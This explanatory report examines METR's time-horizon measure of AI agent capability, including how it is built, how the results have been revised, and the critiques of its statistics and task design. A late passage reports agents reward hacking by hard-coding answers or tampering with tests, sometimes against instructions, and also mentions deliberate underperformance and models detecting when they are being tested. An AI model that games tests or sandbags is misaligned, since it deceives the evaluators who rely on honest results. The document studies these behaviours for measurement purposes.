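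Even modest differences in how a benchmark is run can reverse a ranking. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) compares the scores that OpenAI and Anthropic published for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line coding tasks. GPT-5.5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 88.0 to 84.3 in OpenAI's figures, but Mythos 5 led by 88.0 to about 81 with Anthropic's harness.

The same problem affects close results on tests of professional work. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* lists four leading systems with pass rates between 42.6% and 45.9%, a gap of about four tasks out of 122. Each system used a different harness, so the scores allow a direct comparison of the systems but don't show which model is best.

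## Time horizons: scoring tasks by how long people take

METR's time horizon measures AI agents by how long the tasks they can complete take skilled people. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people an hour, its 50% time horizon is one hour. This puts results on a common scale, whereas pass rates of 48% on one agent benchmark and 20% on another don't show which agent can do more, because the tasks differ in difficulty. The scale runs from questions that take a person a second or two to projects of more than a day, so the same chart can show GPT-2 and models released seven years later.

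### Timing people

Kwa and colleagues built the first version from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour research problems in machine learning. The other 66 were new single-step tasks lasting 1 to 30 seconds, which made it possible to measure models from before 2023. These examples show the range:

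| Task | Time a person takes |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from a list of four files | 3 seconds |
| Look up simple facts on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a fault in the input files for a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Infer from examples how to convert data between formats, and write a program to do it | 56 minutes |
| Write graphics-card code to make a trading simulator about 30 times faster | 8 hours |

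Every task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. Kwa and colleagues estimate that the shortest tasks somebody might pay for as a separate project take people about an hour.

The researchers then collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, totalling 2,529 hours. The people generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which limits the influence of one slow person. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. For 21 tasks, the researchers had no usable human times, so they estimated the lengths.

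People succeeded in only 286 of their 558 attempts at the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, so a 50% success rate is a less lenient standard for an agent than it sounds.

The people also came to each task without knowing the project. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A repair that takes a maintainer 20 minutes could therefore take a contractor from 100 minutes to six hours. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer.

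### Fitting the curve

To test a new model, METR chooses a harness and adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times (about eight in the original study), within limits on tokens and time. Software flags runs that may have passed by reward hacking, and several people review them before METR settles the scores. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

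METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, it sets the pass mark at a human level. On the RE-Bench problems, for example, an agent has to match the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

Kwa and colleagues then fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 100% on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. If t is the time a person needs, the agent's chance of success is

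p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With natural logarithms, this simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure looks for the values of h and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

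t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues group similar tasks and weight each task by one over the square root of its group's size, so that large groups don't dominate the fit. A group of nine tasks then counts as much as three unrelated ones.

Here is a small example with invented data. An agent attempts 40 tasks, ten at each of four lengths, and makes six runs at each task:

| Time a person needs | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
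|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| 15 minutes | 60 | 45 | 75% |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 60 | 15 | 25% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 60 | 6 | 10% |

A curve with h = 45 minutes and β = 1 fits these results exactly. For example, it gives 1 / (1 + 15/45), or 75%, for the 15-minute tasks. The agent's 50% horizon is therefore 45 minutes, even though none of the tasks takes a person 45 minutes. Its 80% horizon is a quarter of that, or about 11 minutes. Under the half-life model, an agent with the same 50% horizon would have only a 0.2% chance of completing the longest tasks, so the choice of curve matters most far from the horizon.

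With β = 1, the odds of success are h/t, so doubling the horizon doubles the odds at every task length but less than doubles the success rate. If the horizon of the agent in the example rose from 45 to 90 minutes, its success rate would rise from 16% to 27% on four-hour tasks and from 75% to 86% on 15-minute tasks. Someone who mainly gives an agent short tasks may hardly notice a change that looks large on METR's chart.

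The success rate at a given length is also an average over different tasks. As described earlier, a GPT-5 agent always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This affects whether retrying a failed task is worthwhile. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance on each attempt at a task in the mixed third. If it fails at a task picked at random from all three groups, a second attempt at that task will succeed only 17% of the time. If it succeeds, a second attempt will succeed 83% of the time. If the agent instead had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task, the second attempt would succeed half the time in both cases.

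### What the horizon doesn't measure

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent spends working. METR says agents work faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, as they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. An agent's run can therefore have far fewer steps than the human time suggests.

The horizon also doesn't measure the share of jobs that AI could do. METR gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean that AI could replace someone who works an eight-hour day. An experienced employee knows the project and the people involved, so they can do the same work faster than the people METR timed. Most jobs also require dealing with other people and producing results that no program can score. METR's tasks come mainly from three technical fields, so they cover few occupations.

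The time horizon mostly measures the length of tasks. A task can take a person eight hours but involve almost entirely one kind of work, as the trading simulator does. The supplier request would take a person about three hours, but a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks would be weak evidence that an agent could complete it. The request combines programming with web research and correspondence, and a program couldn't easily check whether the agent had chosen the best supplier.

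Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it would need to know the horizon at a success rate much higher than 50% or 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Faulty tasks would also affect the result much more. If one task in a hundred were impossible because of a scoring mistake, even a perfect agent would only just reach 99%.

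### Progress up to May 2026

In the original study, Kwa and colleagues estimated a 50% horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. The horizon for o3 was about 3,300 times as long, a difference of nearly 12 doublings. Across all the leading models, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or roughly seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon was much shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

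Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the growth rate than in any single horizon. If their tasks were unusually hard for AI, every model's horizon would be too short, but the growth rate would change much less. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, AI would reach any given length only about two years later, provided growth continued at the same rate. Extending the trend, they projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon (167 hours of human work) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

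They also read the records of failed runs by two models, to see what had improved between them:

| Main cause of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning | 6 | 7 |
| Stopping too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The two columns aren't directly comparable, because o1 succeeded at more tasks, so its failures came from harder ones. Still, GPT-4 often got stuck repeating an action, while o1 did so much less and was more likely to try something else. Stopping too early became the most common cause of failure, and it remained a problem for much stronger models, including GPT-6 Astra on the long command-line tasks described earlier.

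In January 2026, METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, although METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, including these:

| Model | Original tasks (minutes) | Revised tasks (minutes) | Change |
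|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The models hadn't changed. METR attributes the differences mainly to the new selection of tasks and chance variation between runs, and only a small part to a change in the software it used to run the tests.

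Progress looked faster because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. The doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 when measured from 2023 onwards, and from 109 days to 89 when measured from 2024 onwards. Over the whole period since 2019 it stayed at about seven months, though METR had to use the original estimates for the oldest models. A forecast based on these figures depends heavily on the starting date. Horizons grow about 3.6 times in a year at 196 days per doubling, and about 17 times at 89 days.

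The next models soon reached the limits of the revised tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to put a firm upper limit on its ability.

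Hard tasks make the fitted horizon less sensitive to a few results, as the invented example shows. With only the 5-minute and 15-minute tasks, the agent's results would still imply a horizon of 45 minutes, but three more successes in the 60 runs on the 15-minute tasks would raise it to 98 minutes. With the longer tasks included, the same three successes would change it much less.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The newsletter article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that the model completed some tasks that would take skilled people roughly 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was about four hours, according to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The model might well have been able to do longer tasks, but METR didn't have enough of them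 to find out.

Others have estimated horizons from results on other tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By that rule, the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 corresponds to a 16-fold increase. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar internal Anthropic index to estimate that the strongest available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. These estimates assume that the old relationship between general test scores and task length still holds for much longer tasks. They are forecasts of what METR would find, and are weaker evidence than runs on real tasks of that length.

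### The update of November 2026

METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence about public models' ability to speed up AI research and development. The paper's full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The update includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says METR found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months, close to the 131 days METR had found for models since 2023 and much shorter than the seven months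 in the original study.

Models did worse on the more open-ended tasks, which require judgement, than on coding. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks test whether a model knows which questions are worth asking and which results would be informative, which the earlier tasks largely left out. A model can quickly write a design for an evaluation with no errors of execution, and the design can still be worthless because it measures the wrong thing. No program can detect this, so someone with that knowledge has to judge the design. A task that takes people more hours doesn't necessarily require more of this judgment, and breaking the task into small steps with a vote on each, as in the Towers of Hanoi experiment,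 wouldn't help if the underlying idea were poor.

How developers train models may be part of the explanation. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well for coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to use when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to become clear, as when a researcher chooses a new research direction.

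Models are improving at judgement tasks too. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar". Apparently a design can meet or nearly meet METR's bar without being useful to its staff. Two ratings a year apart aren't enough to estimate a doubling time, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

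One of the main uncertainties in applying time horizons to real work is therefore how much they differ between work that can be checked and work that needs judgement. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Company data also suggest that horizons are shorter on everyday research than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents had a 46% success rate in October on research tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours.

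### Horizons in other kinds of work

METR has also compared time horizons across fields and found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the horizons differed in length. It expects the horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If a model can do 12-hour software tasks, a horizon 100 times shorter in another field would be about seven minutes, and one 1,000 times shorter would be about 43 seconds.

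The desktop tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* suggest how large the difference can be. As described in the previous section, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 fully completed at most 24% of the tasks that should take a person less than 45 minutes. Their 50% horizon for fully completing such tasks was therefore below 45 minutes, while METR had already estimated a horizon of 12 hours for an earlier Claude model on software tasks. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ in how strictly they are scored and how their designers estimated human time, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than 16 times.

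How fast the horizon grows can differ even within software engineering. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to well-known open-source programs. Among models released in 2024, the horizon doubled about every 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with every 143 days on METR's own tasks.

Much of this difference may come from how people estimated the times. The SWE-bench figures are estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours getting to know the program. Kwa and colleagues suspect that these figures understate how long an outside contractor would need, especially for the easier repairs. If so, the measured horizons of older models, which could do only easy tasks, will be too short, and progress will appear faster than it was.

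*WeirdML Time Horizons*, an estimate from outside METR, covers a narrower kind of work. It uses WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems. In one problem, each example contains 512 points on a plane. Some form a circle, square, triangle, pentagon or star, and the rest are random noise. The model has to write a program that learns to recognise the shape and finishes running within two minutes.

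The benchmark's creator couldn't afford to pay people to attempt the problems, so he or she asked four language models to predict how long a typical AI researcher would need without AI help. Each prediction covered five levels of success, from a score of 25% to one of 95%. The resulting horizons are three to five times as long as METR's:

| Model | METR's tasks | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 14.5 hours |
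| GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours | 30.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 37.7 hours |

Some of the gap probably comes from the predicted times, which often differed widely between language models, sometimes by more than a factor of ten. Before seeing the predictions, the creator had estimated times for three of the problems, and those estimates were lower by a factor of three at the easiest level and eight at the hardest. Lowering all the predictions to match brings the horizons close to METR's, though the creator thinks this is probably a coincidence. Another difference is that METR let people use language models on the RE-Bench problems, which would shorten the human times and therefore the horizons.

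The growth rate is more reliable. If every predicted time were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. On WeirdML, horizons doubled every 4.8 months between June 2023 and February 2026, or every 5.7 months after the adjustment. The adjustment changes the rate because the predictions seem to be further off for the hardest problems, which matter most for the newest models. Both figures are fairly close to METR's 131 days, or 4.3 months, for a similar period. Horizons therefore grew rapidly on two quite different sets of tasks, though a given model's horizon differs between them by a factor of three to five.

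The WeirdML results also raise doubts about human time as a measure of difficulty. When the creator fitted separate curves for GPT-5, its horizon was shorter for high scores than for low ones. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard for an AI, the curves should have been the same. Errors in the predicted times could explain some of the difference, and so could the nature of the work. A problem that needs a clever idea and very little code might take a person ten hours, and so might one that needs no special insight but a lot of routine programming. An AI model would probably have a much bigger advantage on the second.

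## How far time horizons can be trusted

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 66 hours. Most other reasonable ways of analysing the same runs give shorter horizons, some close to five hours. Critics also object to the success rate METR uses, how it timed people and the kind of tasks it chose. Some of these objections would cast doubt only on the absolute figures, while others would also cast doubt on the growth rate.

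### Too few hard tasks

METR calculates the 95% confidence interval for a time horizon by resampling. It draws task families at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same with the tasks in each family and the runs of each task, then fits a new curve to get a new horizon. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of these horizons form the interval.

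Only a few failures on long tasks keep the estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon from being much longer, so a random sample of tasks that leaves them out raises it sharply. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours.

The 14.5-hour estimate was probably too high because METR's fitting procedure mistakenly included a term that favoured shallow curves, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When METR removed the term in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%.

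Running the same tasks more often would add little information, because an agent that solves a task once will usually solve it again. Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. A curve like METR's would predict about 60% if the runs were independent.

METR therefore needs more long tasks, which are expensive. Paying one person to attempt a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and Lee expects that many programmers would have to quit their jobs to take part. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged set of 228 tasks as nearly saturated. The November update added much longer tasks, but Newsroom America describes their lengths as estimates, which adds another source of error.

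### Other curves through the same results

Tasks far from the horizon also affect its estimate. METR's logistic curve predicts that a strong model will almost certainly succeed on tasks of a few minutes, but models sometimes fail them. The fitting procedure penalises each failure by −ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate the curve predicted. The penalty is 0.69 if the curve predicted 50% and 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%, so one failure on a task that easy counts as much as ten failures near the horizon.

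The fitting procedure reduces the penalties for failures on easy tasks by making the whole curve shallower. A shallower curve drops below 80% at a shorter task length but reaches 50% at a longer one, so these failures can lengthen the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

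In a March 2026 note, METR tried about ten other ways of estimating time horizons. One used the same slope for every model, another capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, and several let the data determine the curve's shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The new estimates mostly stayed within the published intervals.

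METR compared the methods by fitting each one without a given task family and then predicting the results on that family. The logistic curve with a common slope predicted best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of a little over eight hours, so the published figure of 12 hours is probably too long.

### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If p is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, their simpler statistical model is

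ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, β is a slope that all the AI models share, and f converts human time into difficulty. METR uses a straight line for f, while Nguyen and Fithian let it curve, provided difficulty never falls as human time increases.

The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere, so the average half-hour task in METR's set is barely harder for an AI model than the average two-minute one. Models had to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

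The bent curve also predicted results on unseen task families better on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the methods give almost the same curve.

The reanalysis therefore changes the middle of METR's chart much more than its recent end. It also gives a reason for caution about the future, because nobody knows whether the line stays straight beyond 30 hours, where METR's older set had no tasks. Going from a one-day to a one-week horizon could be much easier or much harder than it looks.

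### Success half the time

When METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, some commentators took it as a sign that AI had become too capable for the test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, replied in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that this was true only at a success rate of 50%, which he considers a low bar. He argues that these systems' main weakness is reliability, which a chart of 50% horizons doesn't show.

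The 80% figures support him on the first point. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about four hours, well within the range of METR's tasks, while its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. But the 80% figures are also uncertain, since fitting another reasonable curve can double them.

Whether a 50% success rate is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. Someone who can test a program in five minutes may find an agent useful even if it succeeds only half the time on a day's work. For work where mistakes are serious and hard to detect, METR thinks the success rate may have to exceed 98% before automation is worthwhile.

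METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects horizons at higher reliability to do the same. That is plausible but untested, and the existing curves can't reliably establish a 99% horizon. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was roughly 70 minutes. If METR's curve is accurate up to 99% reliability, the model's 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. Ord's half-life model, given the same 50% horizon, predicts about ten minutes, which is 30 times as long.

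Measuring high success rates reliably would require a much larger set of tasks. METR estimates that it would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. With 30 tasks, an agent with a true success rate of 95% would have a 21% chance of completing them all, so testers could easily mistake it for one that succeeds 99% of the time. With 300 tasks, the same agent would almost never complete them all.

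The tasks would also have to be almost free of errors, since even a few impossible ones would keep every model below a 99% success rate. They would need to be varied too, because a narrow set may leave out the kinds of task on which an otherwise reliable agent occasionally fails.

Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress comes from tools such as code interpreters and checkers rather than from larger models. That matters for predicting whether larger models will keep improving, but it doesn't make the measured time horizon wrong, because METR tests agents together with their tools.

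### The people behind the times

Much of Nathan Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph* (2026) concerns the human completion times. On the HCAST tasks, which cover most of the range from one minute to several hours, 140 people made 563 attempts. METR recruited these people mainly through its employees' professional network. METR's original study used 286 successful attempts on these and similar tasks, about three per task. Witkin argues that so few people, from one social network, can't represent software engineers in general.

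To time skilled professionals, METR needs enough people to average out their differences, but not a representative sample. METR found that 80% of single attempts came within a factor of about three of a task's estimated true length. If four people complete a task, the geometric mean of their times should usually be within a factor of about 1.6 of that length. That error is large for one task but tolerable on a chart that runs from seconds to days.

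Witkin also objects that METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses. Those who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on it. The fastest to succeed received another bonus of the full hourly rate multiplied by the same average.

Suppose the average time is four hours and the rate is $75 an hour. The fastest person earns an extra $300, while working an hour longer earns $75. If the extra hour would lose someone first place, they would gain from it on average only if their chance of coming first was below one in four, which is the average chance among four people. In this example, the incentives to work quickly and to work longer therefore roughly cancel out, though the people most likely to win have more to gain from working quickly.

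The task times that METR estimated rather than measured are a bigger problem. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the lengths of 29% of the tasks because nobody had attempted them or too few people had succeeded. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR says 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could be a four-hour task.

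Such errors probably make the longest listed times too long on average, because overestimated tasks are more likely to end up among the longest. This inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. When METR cut every listed time above eight hours to eight, recent models' 50% horizons fell by 10% to 15%.

METR also tried a method that adds further random errors to the task lengths, records how the horizon changes and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no errors. This lowered the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 by about a third, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. For models before Opus 4.5, the errors made little difference to 50% horizons, so some of the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may come from errors in the task lengths.

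Other choices would have made the task times longer. METR ignores how long people worked before they failed, even though someone giving up after six hours suggests that the task takes more than six. METR acknowledges that counting such attempts would increase the times. Using the ordinary average instead of the geometric mean would increase them by about 25%.

Someone deciding what to give an agent has to allow for the gap in speed between newcomers and people who know the project. If newcomers always took 5 to 18 times as long, as outside contractors did on METR's own software, a 12-hour horizon would correspond to work that takes a project's maintainer between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours, which is the time a manager would save.

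### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks differ from ordinary work in ways that Kwa and colleagues listed themselves and that Witkin considers serious enough to undermine the chart:

- A program scores the result, which limits how open-ended a task can be.
- The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone.
- Few tasks require economy with a limited resource.
- A single mistake is rarely fatal.
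- The surroundings seldom change unless the agent changes them.

The supplier request differs on several of these points. The agent writes to another firm, can't take back a sent email, and works with exchange rates that keep changing.

Kwa and colleagues defined 16 factors based on such differences and used them to score the messiness of every task of a minute or longer. No model in the original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of these tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the main result because the messier tasks are closer to real work.

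The 30% figure is a reason for caution, but it doesn't measure the effect of messiness alone, since messier tasks may also be longer. It also covers only models from early 2025 or earlier. Kwa and colleagues found that performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This is evidence that the trend holds for tasks as messy as those in METR's set, but even the messiest of those have a fixed goal and are scored automatically.

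In some fields, human time may not measure difficulty at all. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's pay and how often a model succeeded. Pay should roughly reflect hours of work, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea behind time horizons, and METR's text does not explain it. A horizon still makes sense for using a computer by sight, since longer tasks are harder. METR found horizons there 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceived the screen poorly.

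Nguyen and Fithian point to similar trouble with questions about videos and with a broad range of economically relevant tasks, where the time a task takes humans predicted AI success poorly. That time predicts success well overall on METR's own software tasks, which justifies using horizons there.

### Work that passes tests but fails review

Work that people would reject can also pass automatic scoring. METR (2026) studied this with SWE-bench Verified, the set of repairs to open-source programs where automatic tests determine whether a repair is correct. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 repairs by five AI models and decided whether they would accept each one into the project. Most of the repairs had passed the tests.

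Maintainers can disagree about good work too, so METR mixed in 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know the source of any repair, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. The models' scores were 24 percentage points lower on average under human review than under automatic scoring. Many rejections were for poor style or ignoring a project's conventions, but some repairs broke other code or didn't fix the original problem.

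Rejections like these could greatly shorten a horizon. In the invented example from the previous section, the agent had a 50% horizon of 45 minutes. If reviewers rejected a quarter of its successes at every task length, the horizon would fall to about 22 minutes. If they rejected half, the success rate would stay below 50% even on the shortest tasks, and there would be no 50% horizon. A fair recalculation would also need new measurements of how long people take, because they take longer to produce work that a maintainer will accept.

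The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a repair after review, so the study doesn't show that agents are incapable of acceptable work. METR expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The repairs were small, and the human versions changed 17 lines on average. METR had earlier reviewed one model's work on 18 much larger tasks, which averaged more than 500 lines, and reports that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result.

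Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works. This was rare in METR's study. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed repairs that had failed the tests, and they found a wrongly rejected repair for only one problem.

Evidence about the growth rate is much weaker. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. Progress may be slower when measured by human review, but five models are too few to show it.

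### Leaked answers and cheating

Agents can also pass a test without doing the intended work, by remembering a published solution or exploiting a fault in the scoring. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in METR's original set and found that 21 of them carried some risk of leaked answers because the tasks or their solutions were public.

METR tested the effect of leaks by dropping the roughly 15% of tasks whose statement and solution it knew were both public. For most models, the 50% horizon changed by only 5% to 10%, sometimes upwards. The check doesn't cover every task in Witkin's broader count, but it suggests leaks explain little of the overall trend.

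The exception was Opus 4.6, whose horizon fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because METR had dropped the research problems from RE-Bench. Opus 4.6 had passed three of these problems in every run. Opus 4.5 had passed one of the three in half of its runs, another in a quarter, and the third in none. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 was also good at similar optimisation problems elsewhere, so METR thinks the successes were probably genuine. If so, the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a measured horizon.

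Agents can also cheat during a run. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes agents that write the expected answers directly into their programs or tamper with the tests, sometimes after being explicitly told not to. The review also reports that individual exploits now tend to involve more steps, and more complex ones.

One study cited by MIRI found that models explicitly justified the exploit in their written reasoning in 72% of cases, often treating it as a legitimate solution. This helps testers who can read the reasoning, but the other 28% of cases lack such a clue. METR counts any exploit that gets past its checks as a success.

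If undetected cheating were concentrated in long tasks, it would mostly affect the 50% horizon. Suppose a third of the invented agent's successes on the two longer groups of tasks came from cheating. Its real successes would then fall from 15 to 10 on the tasks of two and a quarter hours, and from 6 to 4 on those of almost seven hours. A new fit lowers the 50% horizon from 45 minutes to about 36, while the 80% horizon stays at about 11 minutes.

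An agent could also shorten its measured horizon by deliberately doing badly. METR has improved its automatic monitors to look for both this and cheating. It notes that models can often tell when someone is testing them, which makes both harder to rule out.

### The ranking, the trend and the absolute figure

The ranking of models depends least on the details of the method. Nguyen and Fithian almost exactly reproduced METR's chart by plotting each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon and rescaling the results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with an exponential one on mathematics and programming problems. The two curves gave largely the same ranking and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

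Small differences between models' time horizons mean little. METR doesn't think it makes much sense to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. It does say that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because the same easy or hard tasks affect every model.

The rapid growth in horizons is also well supported for software tasks with automatic checks. Release dates aren't used to estimate horizons, so the fitting procedure doesn't build in the upward trend. Nguyen and Fithian don't challenge the trend either. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons much better than a straight line. Lowering a recent model's horizon by 35% removes only 0.62 doublings, which is less than three months of growth at the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days.

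The exact growth rate is less certain, particularly since the end of 2025, when the tests began to have too few tasks hard enough for the strongest models. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 may be real or a statistical artefact. Past growth also does not guarantee future growth. Marcus compares forecasts that extend the trend to expecting a baby that doubled its weight in four months to keep doubling it until leaving for college.

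The absolute figure is the least reliable of the three. These are the 50% horizons, in hours, that METR's results imply for Opus 4.6 under different assumptions:

| Curve | All tasks | Adjusted for errors in task lengths | Also without public tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic curve | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Logistic, same slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
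| Weibull | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

After the adjustment for errors in task lengths, the four curves give similar answers, so the tasks and their estimated lengths matter more than the choice of curve. METR warns against relying heavily on the adjusted figures, and leaving out the public tasks may discard genuine successes. But even the lowest estimate is more than five hours, and the gap between 12.0 and 5.2 hours equals only about five months of progress at the recent rate. It is therefore reasonable to say that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of several hours on self-contained software tasks that a program can score. The same figure can't be applied to work that a person has to judge, or to tasks where the agent must succeed almost every time.

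## Comparisons with professionals on finished work

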